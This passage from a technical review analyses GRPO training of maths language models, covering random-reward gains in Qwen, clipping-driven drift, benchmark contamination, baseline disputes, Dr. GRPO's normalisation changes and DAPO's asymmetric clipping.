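| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

These differences may explain why the gains did not carry over to other models. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and false rewards nearly always left accuracy flat or lowered it. The Llama Instruct models and OLMo2-7B never wrote code, so training had no coding habit to amplify. OLMo2-7B-SFT almost always wrote code, but it was less accurate when it did. Even within the Qwen2.5-Math family, the 1.5B model gained from random rewards only after about 100 steps.

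Accuracy is a poor measure of drift for the same reason. A flat score in Llama could mean that the model did not change, or that it shifted toward a behaviour that neither helps nor hurts accuracy. OLMo2-7B-SFT and Qwen2.5-7B would be a better test because their most common behaviour, writing code, lowers accuracy. But both already used code in more than 90% of solutions, so their code use could hardly increase. Under true rewards, it decreased in both models.

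### Switching clipping off

Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways. In the first, they deleted the clip function from the objective and kept the eight updates per sampling phase. In the second, they enlarged the minibatch from 128 rollouts to all 1,024. In the third, they sampled only 8 prompts at a time, which gives 128 rollouts in total. The second and third leave a single update per phase, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

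With clipping on, code use and accuracy rose together. None of the unclipped runs reproduced this over 650 steps. In another comparison, over several random seeds and 200 steps, the clipped runs improved consistently, while the unclipped runs did not improve on average. Among the unclipped runs, those with the clip function deleted had very erratic results, and a few reached high accuracy. Those with changed batch sizes stayed within a narrow range.

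Part of that stability comes from doing less training. With one update per step instead of eight, a run makes as many updates in 200 steps as a clipped run makes in 25. This matters less for the longer runs, which make 650 updates. A clipped run makes 400 in its first 50 steps, and accuracy had already improved noticeably by then. But the comparison across seeds measures accuracy, and the evidence on code use comes from fewer runs.

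A few runs that all end in code are weak evidence of drift towards code, because chance alone would often produce the same result. Suppose the share of code starts at 65% and wanders, with no preferred direction, until the model writes code always or never. It would end at "always" in 65% of runs. Three runs would all end there 27% of the time, and six runs 7.5% of the time. The evidence becomes convincing only if matched unclipped runs end differently.

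The reported gains also changed between versions of the paper. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an account by co-author Nathan Lambert from the first release in May 2025, gives gains of 15.8 points for random rewards, 24.6 for true ones and 19.8 for the format reward. A few weeks later the same three figures were 21.4, 29.1 and 13.8. Shifts of about five points in both directions show how much such numbers depend on the particular run or the details of evaluation.

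In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues also present clipping as the explanation, having earlier offered it as a hypothesis. The abstract keeps the headline numbers but adds a warning that large gains from random rewards need not reflect any real improvement in capability.

### The opposite result

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems, learning rate and clipping threshold. Accuracy often improved with clipping off and sometimes declined with it on. They also tried tighter thresholds of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% accuracy whatever the threshold. Halving the group size to 8 let most runs improve but made training less stable.

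Both groups saw some unclipped runs reach high accuracy, and both saw large differences between seeds. They disagree about whether clipped runs reliably improve on average, and whether unclipped runs improve on average at all. Chen and colleagues say that one difference between the setups is the prompt, because the earlier experiment left out the instruction to put the final answer in a box. But Shao and colleagues say they used the model's official system prompt, which contains that instruction. The cause of the discrepancy is therefore unclear.

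Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training without clipping, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy collapsed. With clipping, it improved without collapsing. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain much, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend when its training problems came from past AIME competitions, which are hard for it.

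From this they conclude that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones do not. To explain it, they calculate how much of the push toward correct answers a random reward destroys. In a group of $G$ rollouts of which $n_c$ are correct, a true reward gives the correct ones a total push of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, measured as reward above the group's average. The loss $\Delta$ from replacing that reward with a fair coin has

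$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \text{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}.$$

When 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, the expected loss is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. When 12 are correct, the figures are 3 and 0.87. The smaller spread could explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less during training.

Losing less of the true reward's push under random rewards does not explain why strong models improve. The expected loss equals the whole push, so the average push left is zero for strong and weak models alike. A strong model loses less only because the true reward would have given it a smaller push. If strong models do improve on average, the push must come from another source.

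### Concentration without agreement on accuracy

The results are much more consistent on how clipping affects the policy. Chen and colleagues report that entropy fell steadily in clipped runs and could rise in unclipped ones. This fits the earlier finding that the average probability of the model's own tokens rose only with clipping on. Park and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on random rewards with clipping, and entropy fell in all three. They also found that the effects of the two clipping limits persisted when the objective included a Kullback–Leibler penalty.

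The concentration therefore also occurs in models other than Qwen, even if the large gains do not. This supports Shao and colleagues' view that the bias operates in every model but helps only those whose dominant habits happen to produce correct answers. Chen and colleagues accept that the concentration occurs but deny that it explains the gains, because accuracy in their runs rose with entropy in some cases and fell with it in others. Their objection concerns benchmark scores, but a policy can also concentrate on a behaviour that lowers accuracy, and that would be equally relevant to the study of drift.

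They also argue that clipping has too small an effect to matter, because the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times larger than the correction. The rough check of that argument below does not come from either group.

That factor compares values of the objective, so it greatly understates the change in the gradient for tokens that clipping affects. For example, a token with an advantage of +1 and a ratio that has reached 1.25 contributes 1.25 to the objective without clipping and 1.2 with it. This is a correction of only 4%, but clipping reduces the token's gradient to zero.

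The factor is also a lower bound, so a steady push would need at least the roughly 290 updates estimated earlier to overtake the noise. If the true factor were 100, it would need 10,000 updates, and a run of 300 steps has only 2,400. Because a steady push eventually outgrows noise, a ratio for a single update cannot rule out that clipping matters, but this does not prove that it does.

Suppose a minibatch holds 128 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, all token gradients have the same size, and upper clipping removes 0.1% of them, or 128. If the signs of the 128,000 gradients were independent, their sum would typically be about 358 units per update, the square root of 128,000. If the 128 missing gradients all pointed the same way, the bias from removing them would exceed the accumulated noise after about eight updates. But tokens in a rollout share one advantage. If the gradients within each rollout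 all pointed the same way, the noise would be about 11,300 units per update, and the bias would take about 7,800 updates to exceed it.

The actual runs fall between these extremes, so the answer depends on how closely the affected gradients align, which can't be determined by counting clipped tokens. The entropy measurements are more direct evidence. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, clipping a fraction of a percent of tokens was enough to make entropy fall instead of rise. An effect of that size could plausibly change how often a model uses one method or another, though its accuracy might not change.

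### Leaked problems

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the finding that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but had little effect on that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, or lowered it. They then gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, Qwen completed no problem word for word.

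Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions to test models on problems they could not have memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained on these with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that the gains from false rewards come from leaked problems rather than mathematical strength.

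This is strong evidence that memorization inflated the MATH-500 scores, and it fits the near-disappearance of the gains on AIME 2025. It is weaker evidence against drift. Leaked problems explain why a shift toward familiar text would raise a score, but not what shifts the model when the reward is random. Clipping is one possible cause. A model could move just as far on random arithmetic without any gain if the habit it moves toward does not help with arithmetic. The model did change on the arithmetic problems, where Wu and colleagues found that its responses before and after training resembled each other less than on MATH-500.

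*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the memory explanation by trying to locate the layers that switch the network from reasoning to recall. In its tests for these layers, it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. This definition assumes a link between leaked answers and the gains, so the tests cannot establish one.

The gains of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, which Chen and colleagues cite against the contamination account, are not clear counterexamples to it. QwQ-32B also comes from the Qwen team. Chen and colleagues describe the Llama family as uncontaminated in one passage, but in another they say that the base and teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B both show contamination on MATH-500. Their better argument is that exposure to the test is not sufficient for a large gain, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have seen the same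 leaked problems and gained little.

### Prompts and weak baselines

The starting accuracy of 49.4% is disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including Shao and colleagues', and argue that most of them understate the models' accuracy before training. In the discussion under their LessWrong post, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, they put the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64%, citing a standardised evaluation and two other papers. From that baseline, a final accuracy of 70.8% would be a gain of 6 or 7 points instead of 21.4.

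One commenter objected that a better evaluation might add the same 15 points to the trained model. The authors agreed that someone should test both models the same way, but said the trained weights were not available.

Shao and colleagues partly answer this question in an appendix, where they tried five prompts on the untrained model. Accuracy ranged from 49.4% with the official prompt to 68.8% with meaningless Latin filler text, which is only two points below the result of training on random rewards. They then trained the model with each prompt. The three prompts that started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% ended with similar accuracies. A better prompt therefore raised the starting accuracy much more than the final accuracy, contrary to the idea of a constant bonus.

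Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. The template considerably lowers the base model's accuracy, and much of the apparent gain from training only restores the accuracy the model has without the template.

So most of the 21.4 points probably do not represent new mathematical ability. The rise in code use is harder to dismiss, because it was measured on the same model with the same prompt before and after training, and a poor choice of prompt cannot by itself produce a change over time. The prompt can still affect the size of the change. If an unusual prompt makes the model about equally likely to answer in either style, training has more room to shift it in either direction, so the result would depend on the prompt even if the drift is real.

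Differences in training and evaluation may also explain some of the disagreement between laboratories. Oertell and colleagues, whose GRPO runs raised accuracy on one seed and lowered it on another, trained on a different problem set. According to Chen and colleagues, they also used a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, a quarter of what the model allows. The model may fail a problem because it reaches that limit before finishing, so random changes in the length of its solutions could look like changes in reasoning.

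The two-action experiment of Oertell and colleagues avoids all these difficulties because it involves no language model, benchmark or prompt. Both actions had the same average reward, yet GRPO favoured whichever was more likely at the start. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, showed no such preference. This is the clearest sign that GRPO can drift toward common behaviour even when the reward does not favour it. But GRPO both divides by the standard deviation and clips, while REINFORCE does neither, so the comparison alone does not show which is responsible.

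## What does Dr. GRPO remove, and what does it leave?

The two-action experiment leaves both the division by the standard deviation and clipping as possible causes of GRPO's drift. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") drops that division and keeps the clipping. It also drops the division by response length. Liu and colleagues introduced it in March 2025. With $\rho_{i,t}$ as the importance ratio, its objective is

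$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big\{\rho_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde A_i\big\}\right],\qquad \tilde A_i=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

The constant $L$ is the same for every response in the run, for instance the maximum number of tokens the model may write. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average reward. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25 each, whereas GRPO would give 1.73 and −0.58.

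The argument for both deletions comes from the policy gradient. The score of a response is the sum of its token scores, and the true gradient multiplies that sum by the reward minus a baseline, without dividing by length or standard deviation. On-policy, Dr. GRPO's average update therefore has the same direction as the gradient of expected reward. Its size is $(G-1)/G$ times that of the true gradient because the group average includes each response's own reward, but a larger learning rate can compensate.

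### Three ways to average over tokens

For example, GRPO might sample four answers to one prompt, two correct (300 and 600 tokens) and two wrong (100 and 1,000 tokens). The correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length, so it penalises the short wrong answer by 0.01 per token and the long one by 0.001. It also rewards the 300-token correct answer more per token than the 600-token one.

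*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages over all the tokens in the group instead. The four answers total 2,000 tokens, so this amounts to dividing each answer by the group's average length of 500. Dr. GRPO divides by the constant $L$. The table compares the three methods on the two wrong answers, with $L=3{,}000$, the advantage held at −1 and the common factor $1/G$ left out.

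| Method | Divisor | Penalty per token, 100-token answer | Penalty per token, 1,000-token answer | Total penalty, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the answer's own length | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 / 1 |
| DAPO | the group's average length | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 / 2 |
| Dr. GRPO | a constant | 0.00033 | 0.00033 | 0.033 / 0.33 |

Only the relative weights of tokens matter here, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. Within a group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO both weight all tokens equally. Across groups, DAPO gives tokens less weight on prompts that draw long answers, because its divisor grows with the group's average answer length, while Dr. GRPO gives tokens the same weight on every prompt.

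Yu and colleagues made the change because they found that GRPO's averaging penalized gibberish and repetition in very long answers too weakly, and that entropy and response length then rose in an unhealthy way. The averaging also gave too little weight to the reasoning in good long answers. In their sequence of additions to GRPO, this one raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, though they credit it with steadier training. DAPO still divides by the standard deviation.

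*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) disputes that counting tokens equally is neutral, showing that the balance between positive and negative advantages then depends on how long the correct and incorrect answers are. In the example above, the wrong answers contain 1,100 of the 2,000 tokens and so carry 55% of the weight. If there were equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, but the wrong ones were three times as long, they would carry 75%. Dr. GRPO has the same dependence on length within a group.

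*VL Norm* (2025) nevertheless classes Dr. GRPO as unbiased, and GRPO and DAPO as biased, because the two papers use "biased" differently. The true gradient also sums over tokens, which gives long answers more terms, so an unbiased estimator of it has the same imbalance. *VL Norm* also finds that an unbiased estimator can be noisier. If the variance of a response's gradient grows in proportion to its length, GRPO's averaging has the least noise relative to its signal, and DAPO and Dr. GRPO have the same higher ratio.

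### Did wrong answers get shorter?

Liu and colleagues tested their correction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was about the same. The difference in length was similar for a Llama model given extra mathematical pretraining.

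The best-known Dr. GRPO result is a 7B model that reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs. It averaged 51.4% over the five benchmarks, against 38.2% for the untrained model under its best prompt. This shows that Dr. GRPO works as a training method, but not how much of the gain came from the two deletions, because there is no GRPO run with the same recipe to compare it with.

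Long wrong answers by themselves are weak evidence of the length bias. Hard questions need more reasoning and produce more failures, so wrong answers would be longer even under an unbiased algorithm. This confounder also applies to the finding in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging.

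Liu and colleagues raise the point themselves, and their figures for DeepSeek's models illustrate it. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3-Base's wrong answers averaged 1,039 characters and its correct ones 621. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that model with GRPO, averaged 8,206 and 4,965. Both averages grew about eightfold, so the ratio between them barely changed (1.67 before, 1.65 after). If the length bias had been the main cause, wrong answers should have grown faster. However, the comparison excludes responses that hit the length limit, which may include the longest wrong answers.

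*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect a modest effect. GRPO favors short correct answers and long wrong ones, and these opposing effects on length roughly cancel in a typical step, though less so in GSPO. Training on wrong answers alone removes that balance. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a 1.5B model this way, and it still rose from 28.8% to 35.0% on AIME 2024, close to the 36.4% it reached with both kinds of answer. They report that their findings held when they checked them against the length bias.

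The bias also appears in PPO code. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divide by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers kept the habit from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every block of text has the same length. Readers therefore can't reliably infer which average a paper's code computed from its choice of algorithm.

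GRPO's division by response length affects drift between equally rewarded behaviours, but it does not favour common behaviour as such. Suppose one early token commits a model to either algebra, which takes 200 tokens, or enumerating cases, which takes 400. When both succeed, GRPO reinforces the choice of algebra twice as strongly each time it occurs, whichever method was more common at the start. This works against the habitual method if it is the longer one. Reasoning about how a grader will score the answer also adds length, so GRPO would reinforce each token of that reasoning less when the answer is correct and penalise each token less when it is wrong. Dr. GRPO removes both effects.

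### The standard deviation sets the size of the update

Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much each prompt counts. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive this effect exactly for right-or-wrong rewards, leaving aside clipping and the length division.

Let $k$ of the $G$ answers be correct and write $m=k/G$. The rewards then have standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of $(1-m)/\sigma$ and each wrong one $-m/\sigma$. Let $\bar S_+$ and $\bar S_-$ be the average scores of the correct and the wrong answers. There are $mG$ correct answers and $(1-m)G$ wrong ones, so the group's update is

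$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_iS_i=m\,\frac{1-m}{\sigma}\,\bar S_+-(1-m)\,\frac{m}{\sigma}\,\bar S_-=\frac{m(1-m)}{\sigma}\,(\bar S_+-\bar S_-)=\sigma\,(\bar S_+-\bar S_-).$$

The last step uses $m(1-m)=\sigma^2$. Without the division by $\sigma$, every advantage is multiplied by $\sigma$, and the update becomes $\sigma^2(\bar S_+-\bar S_-)$. For a given group, both methods move the model in the same direction, away from its wrong answers and toward its correct ones, but by different amounts.

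| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer, GRPO | Advantage of a correct answer, Dr. GRPO | Size of update, GRPO ($\sigma$) | Size of update, Dr. GRPO ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The group with one correct answer gets 66% of the weight of the evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight than the true gradient does, but it still learns most from prompts the model solves about half the time.

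With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to changing the objective. Dr. GRPO maximizes the success rate $p$, while GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. An extra percentage point of accuracy therefore raises GRPO's objective more than twice as much at 5% or 95% as at 50%.

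The size of this effect depends on the training set. Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, each labeled with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts. Prompts that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time receive 13.9% of the gradient weight under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. Prompts with success rates between 40% and 60% receive 22.8% under Dr. GRPO and 17.5% under GRPO.

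Those figures hold for very large groups. With eight rollouts, many groups on extreme prompts have identical rewards and contribute nothing under either method. In a simulation of this case, the share on extreme prompts was 14.3% for Dr. GRPO and 17.0% for GRPO. The difficulty bias is therefore real but fairly small for common group sizes.

The simulation used 6,000 artificial prompts, each with one parameter that set its success rate, and starting difficulties drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the hardest quarter of prompts to an average success rate of 0.99, and Dr. GRPO to 0.88. Some of this gap may exist only because GRPO learns faster. Since $\sigma$ is never above 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles every update, so at an equal learning rate GRPO would be ahead on prompts of any difficulty. The artificial prompts also share no parameters, so progress on one cannot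 help or hurt another as it can in a language model.

The difficulty weighting cannot by itself favor one correct method over another on the same prompt, because every correct answer in a group gets the same advantage, with or without the division. It can favor one method over another when they succeed on different prompts. If a rare approach is the only one that works on hard problems, and the usual approach works on medium ones, Dr. GRPO cuts the rare approach's relative weight from 66% to 44% in the example above, so correcting the bias would help the usual approach.

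### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

The division has another effect, which appears when the reward can take many values instead of just right or wrong. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of events that partly depend on chance. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability, so training should favor accurate probabilities.

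The first experiment had 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. The "language model" was minimal and output one of 99 tokens, which stood for the probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. Under GRPO, it learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning a gene off or down with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect some measured property of a cell. The table gives the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) and the accuracy when a prediction above 50% counts as a yes.

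| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by standard deviation | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Removing the division almost completely fixed the calibration. Accuracy was nearly the same in every row, so a benchmark that measured only accuracy would not have shown the problem.

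For example, suppose an event has a true chance of 80% and the model's predictions cluster closely around 80%. A prediction one percentage point higher scores about 0.0125 higher if the event happens and about 0.05 lower if it doesn't. The gain is a quarter of the loss but comes four times as often, so the two cancel on average and the model stays at 80%.

But all rollouts in a group share the same outcome. Rewards are spread four times as widely in groups where the event did not happen as in groups where it did. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the gain and the loss become equal in size. The upward push still comes four times as often as the downward one, and the prediction climbs toward 99%. Bereket and Leskovec also find that the bias strengthens as the model grows more confident.

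*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to state its uncertainty in numbers. Removing the division raised the model's average faithfulness score across tasks by 0.06.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also create drift between behaviours with the same average reward. Suppose one behaviour always earns 0.25, while another earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. In a group of two with one rollout of each, the division gives the rollout with the higher reward +1 and the other −1, regardless of the gap between them. The steady behaviour wins three times out of four, so its average advantage is +0.5. The division therefore favours the behaviour that wins more often, even if it wins by less. Without the division, the risky behaviour gets +0.375 a quarter of the time and −0.125 otherwise,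 so both behaviours have an average advantage of zero.

This cannot happen when every reward is 0 or 1, because the chance of a 1 then determines both the average and the whole distribution. Two behaviours with the same average therefore have the same distribution. Likewise, if the rewards in the two-action experiment had the same distribution for both actions, and not just the same average, the division cannot have created a preference in the average update. Clipping would then be the remaining possible cause.

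The division also matters when rewards depend on the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates the final shares of two surviving answers when training includes a diversity bonus. With groups of four, the share of one answer settles at 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9B model trained with the division ended at 0.695, which is 0.18 below the share calculated without it.

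### The case for keeping the division

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. When the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds on a prompt, a small change in its parameters barely alters the success rate, so the objective is nearly flat and a larger step is safe. Near a 50% success rate, the objective can curve more sharply, so smaller steps are safer. They prove that the curvature is at most proportional to the variance of the reward, so the division lengthens the steps where the objective is flat.

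This gives a better convergence bound for the update divided by the standard deviation than for the undivided one, provided that the standard deviation averages below 0.4 across prompts and steps. In a run with a 7B model, the standard deviation ended at about 0.19. The proof for standard GRPO also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are unrelated. This was roughly true at the start of training but less so by the end.

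Their experiments support a benefit from the division in some conditions. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on GSM8K, the methods performed about equally for the first 100 steps. By step 300, training with the division was ahead by about 3 points of training accuracy on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and the lead then narrowed. A 7B model that could already solve most of its training problems showed no clear difference across three seeds. The division did help that model on a harder training set, but the test on held-out problems used only one seed.

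Their theory assumes that each question has exactly one correct output. This simplification is common in convergence proofs, but it excludes cases where two correct methods compete, so the theory does not cover drift between them.

Removing the division can also do harm when a model is trained for several goals. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with separate rewards for a correct call and for the correct format. Before training, 4.7% of its outputs had the correct format. GRPO raised this to 76.3%, but GRPO without the division lowered it to 0%, averaged over five runs. Accuracy was almost the same without the division (29.3% against 30.2%). The initially rare correct format disappeared despite having its own reward, even though removing the division brings the update closer to the true gradient.

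Noise is an argument against the division. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reasoning collapse in models trained as agents, derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt. With the division, that bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's reward, so a prompt whose answers hardly differ in reward gets a large and unreliable update. Ge and colleagues want to give these same prompts larger steps, but their proofs assume exact gradients for each prompt and so do not account for this noise.

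The division therefore looks reasonable for right-or-wrong problems despite a modest drawback, particularly if the hardest problems matter most. The calibration results are strong evidence against using it when rewards depend on chance.

### Clipping remains

Both biases that Dr. GRPO removes act through the reward. In the random-reward test, the two divisions that cause them only rescale terms that cancel on average, so deleting the divisions cannot remove any movement seen in the test.

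Clipping depends on the sign of the advantage in Dr. GRPO just as it does in GRPO, but its effect on the gradient is smaller. For groups of 16 and fair-coin rewards, the factor $\mu$ in the clipping formula falls from 0.48 to about 0.23. All other gradients shrink by about the same factor, so the effect of clipping is about as strong relative to the noise as before. AdamW's rescaling also largely undoes the reduction.

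The constant divisor does change how much each response contributes to that pull. Under GRPO, a clipped token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the influence of one in a 100-token response, while under Dr. GRPO the two have equal influence. If the tokens that cross the limits are spread evenly through the text, more of the drift should come from long responses than under GRPO.

The limited experimental evidence is consistent with this reasoning. Park and colleagues left out the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, and their random-reward runs still lost entropy. Their stated objective keeps the division by response length, so they tested only one of the two deletions. Dividing by a constant instead should not change the outcome, because the constant does not depend on the sign of the advantage. Bereket and Leskovec, by contrast, saw no effect of clipping on calibration, even with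 ten updates per batch and a limit as tight as 0.001. Their reward has a single best prediction for each question, so it corrects any move away from that prediction. A reward does not correct shifts between behaviours that it scores equally, so a small effect from clipping can accumulate there.

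## Does asymmetric clipping stop the drift?

DAPO changes the clipping that Dr. GRPO keeps. Its clip-higher rule raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.2, so a token in a rewarded answer can gain more probability before clipping sets its gradient to zero.

*DAPO* raises the upper clipping limit, a change it calls clip-higher, to prevent entropy collapse. It reports that in early runs with symmetric limits, entropy fell quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. The paper attributes this to the upper limit, which holds back rare tokens but not very common ones. Tokens that crossed the limit had an average probability below 0.2, consistent with this explanation. With clip-higher, entropy stayed higher and the samples were more varied. The team left the lower limit unchanged because they expected a looser one to push the probability of rare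 tokens to zero.

These runs used a real answer checker, and learning from real rewards also changes entropy. They show that the upper limit affects how concentrated the policy becomes, but not whether any reward-independent drift remains.

### How much room the higher limit gives

| Probability at sampling | Upper limit at $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.2$ | Upper limit at $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$ |
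|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | out of reach |
| 0.90 | out of reach | out of reach |

Clip-higher gives a token at 0.01 only 0.08 percentage points of extra room. It also lowers the probability above which upper clipping can never occur from 0.833 to 0.781, so a few more of the common tokens escape it. *BandPO* points out that below this threshold the room still scales with the old probability, so a token at 0.50 has 50 times as much as one at 0.01 under either setting. Clip-higher therefore makes upper clipping rarer but hardly changes the asymmetry between rare and common tokens.

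*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that, even with clip-higher on, upper clipping still often affected tokens at uncertain positions, and more often at higher entropy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* lists the tokens from rewarded answers that most often exceeded a ratio of 1.28 during a GRPO run with Qwen3-4B-Base. The top 50 include "Wait", "Instead", "Since" and "If", words at which a solution can change direction. The list also contains "the", digits and brackets. Because it ranks tokens by how often clipping blocked them, words that are frequent in any solution would appear on it anyway.

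The effect of asymmetric clipping on drift depends on how far probabilities move between sampling phases. In the earlier example, with two possible tokens at 90% and 10%, symmetric clipping pushed the rarer token down harder than up. With an upper limit of 0.28, clipping starts when the rarer token's log-odds rise by 0.28 or fall by 0.25. The table shows the average downward push divided by the average upward push, assuming that random changes in the log-odds are normally distributed with mean zero.

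| Standard deviation of the move in log-odds | Down/up ratio at $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.2$ | Down/up ratio at $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

When moves are small, clip-higher reverses the drift and the rarer token gains probability, but when they are large, it only weakens the drift towards the common token. The same clipping limits could therefore have opposite effects at different learning rates or with different numbers of updates per sampling phase.

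### Runs with varied limits

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on coin-flip rewards with several pairs of clipping limits and three seeds for each pair. Entropy fell when both limits were 0.2 but rose when they removed only the upper one. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy and loosening the lower limit reduced it, and the same happened with a Llama model. Entropy also fell under symmetric limits when the coin was biased to reward 30% or 70% of rollouts, and when the rewards came from a normal distribution.

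Removing the upper limit therefore made entropy rise instead of just stopping its fall. The remaining lower clipping probably contributed to the rise, because it raises the probability of rare tokens that have become less likely. It may not be the only cause, since Chen and colleagues saw entropy rise in runs with no clipping.

When a real answer checker supplied the reward, the two clipping limits had the same opposing effects on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but entropy fell even without the upper limit. Park and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward, which suppresses incorrect reasoning. The fall is ordinary learning if only wrong answers are disappearing, but some correct methods might be disappearing too, and total entropy can't distinguish the two cases.

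They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO's training problems and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. In the table, pass@32 is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 32 tries, and mean@32 is its average accuracy over those tries. Each figure is an average over three runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Clipping limits | pass@32 | mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
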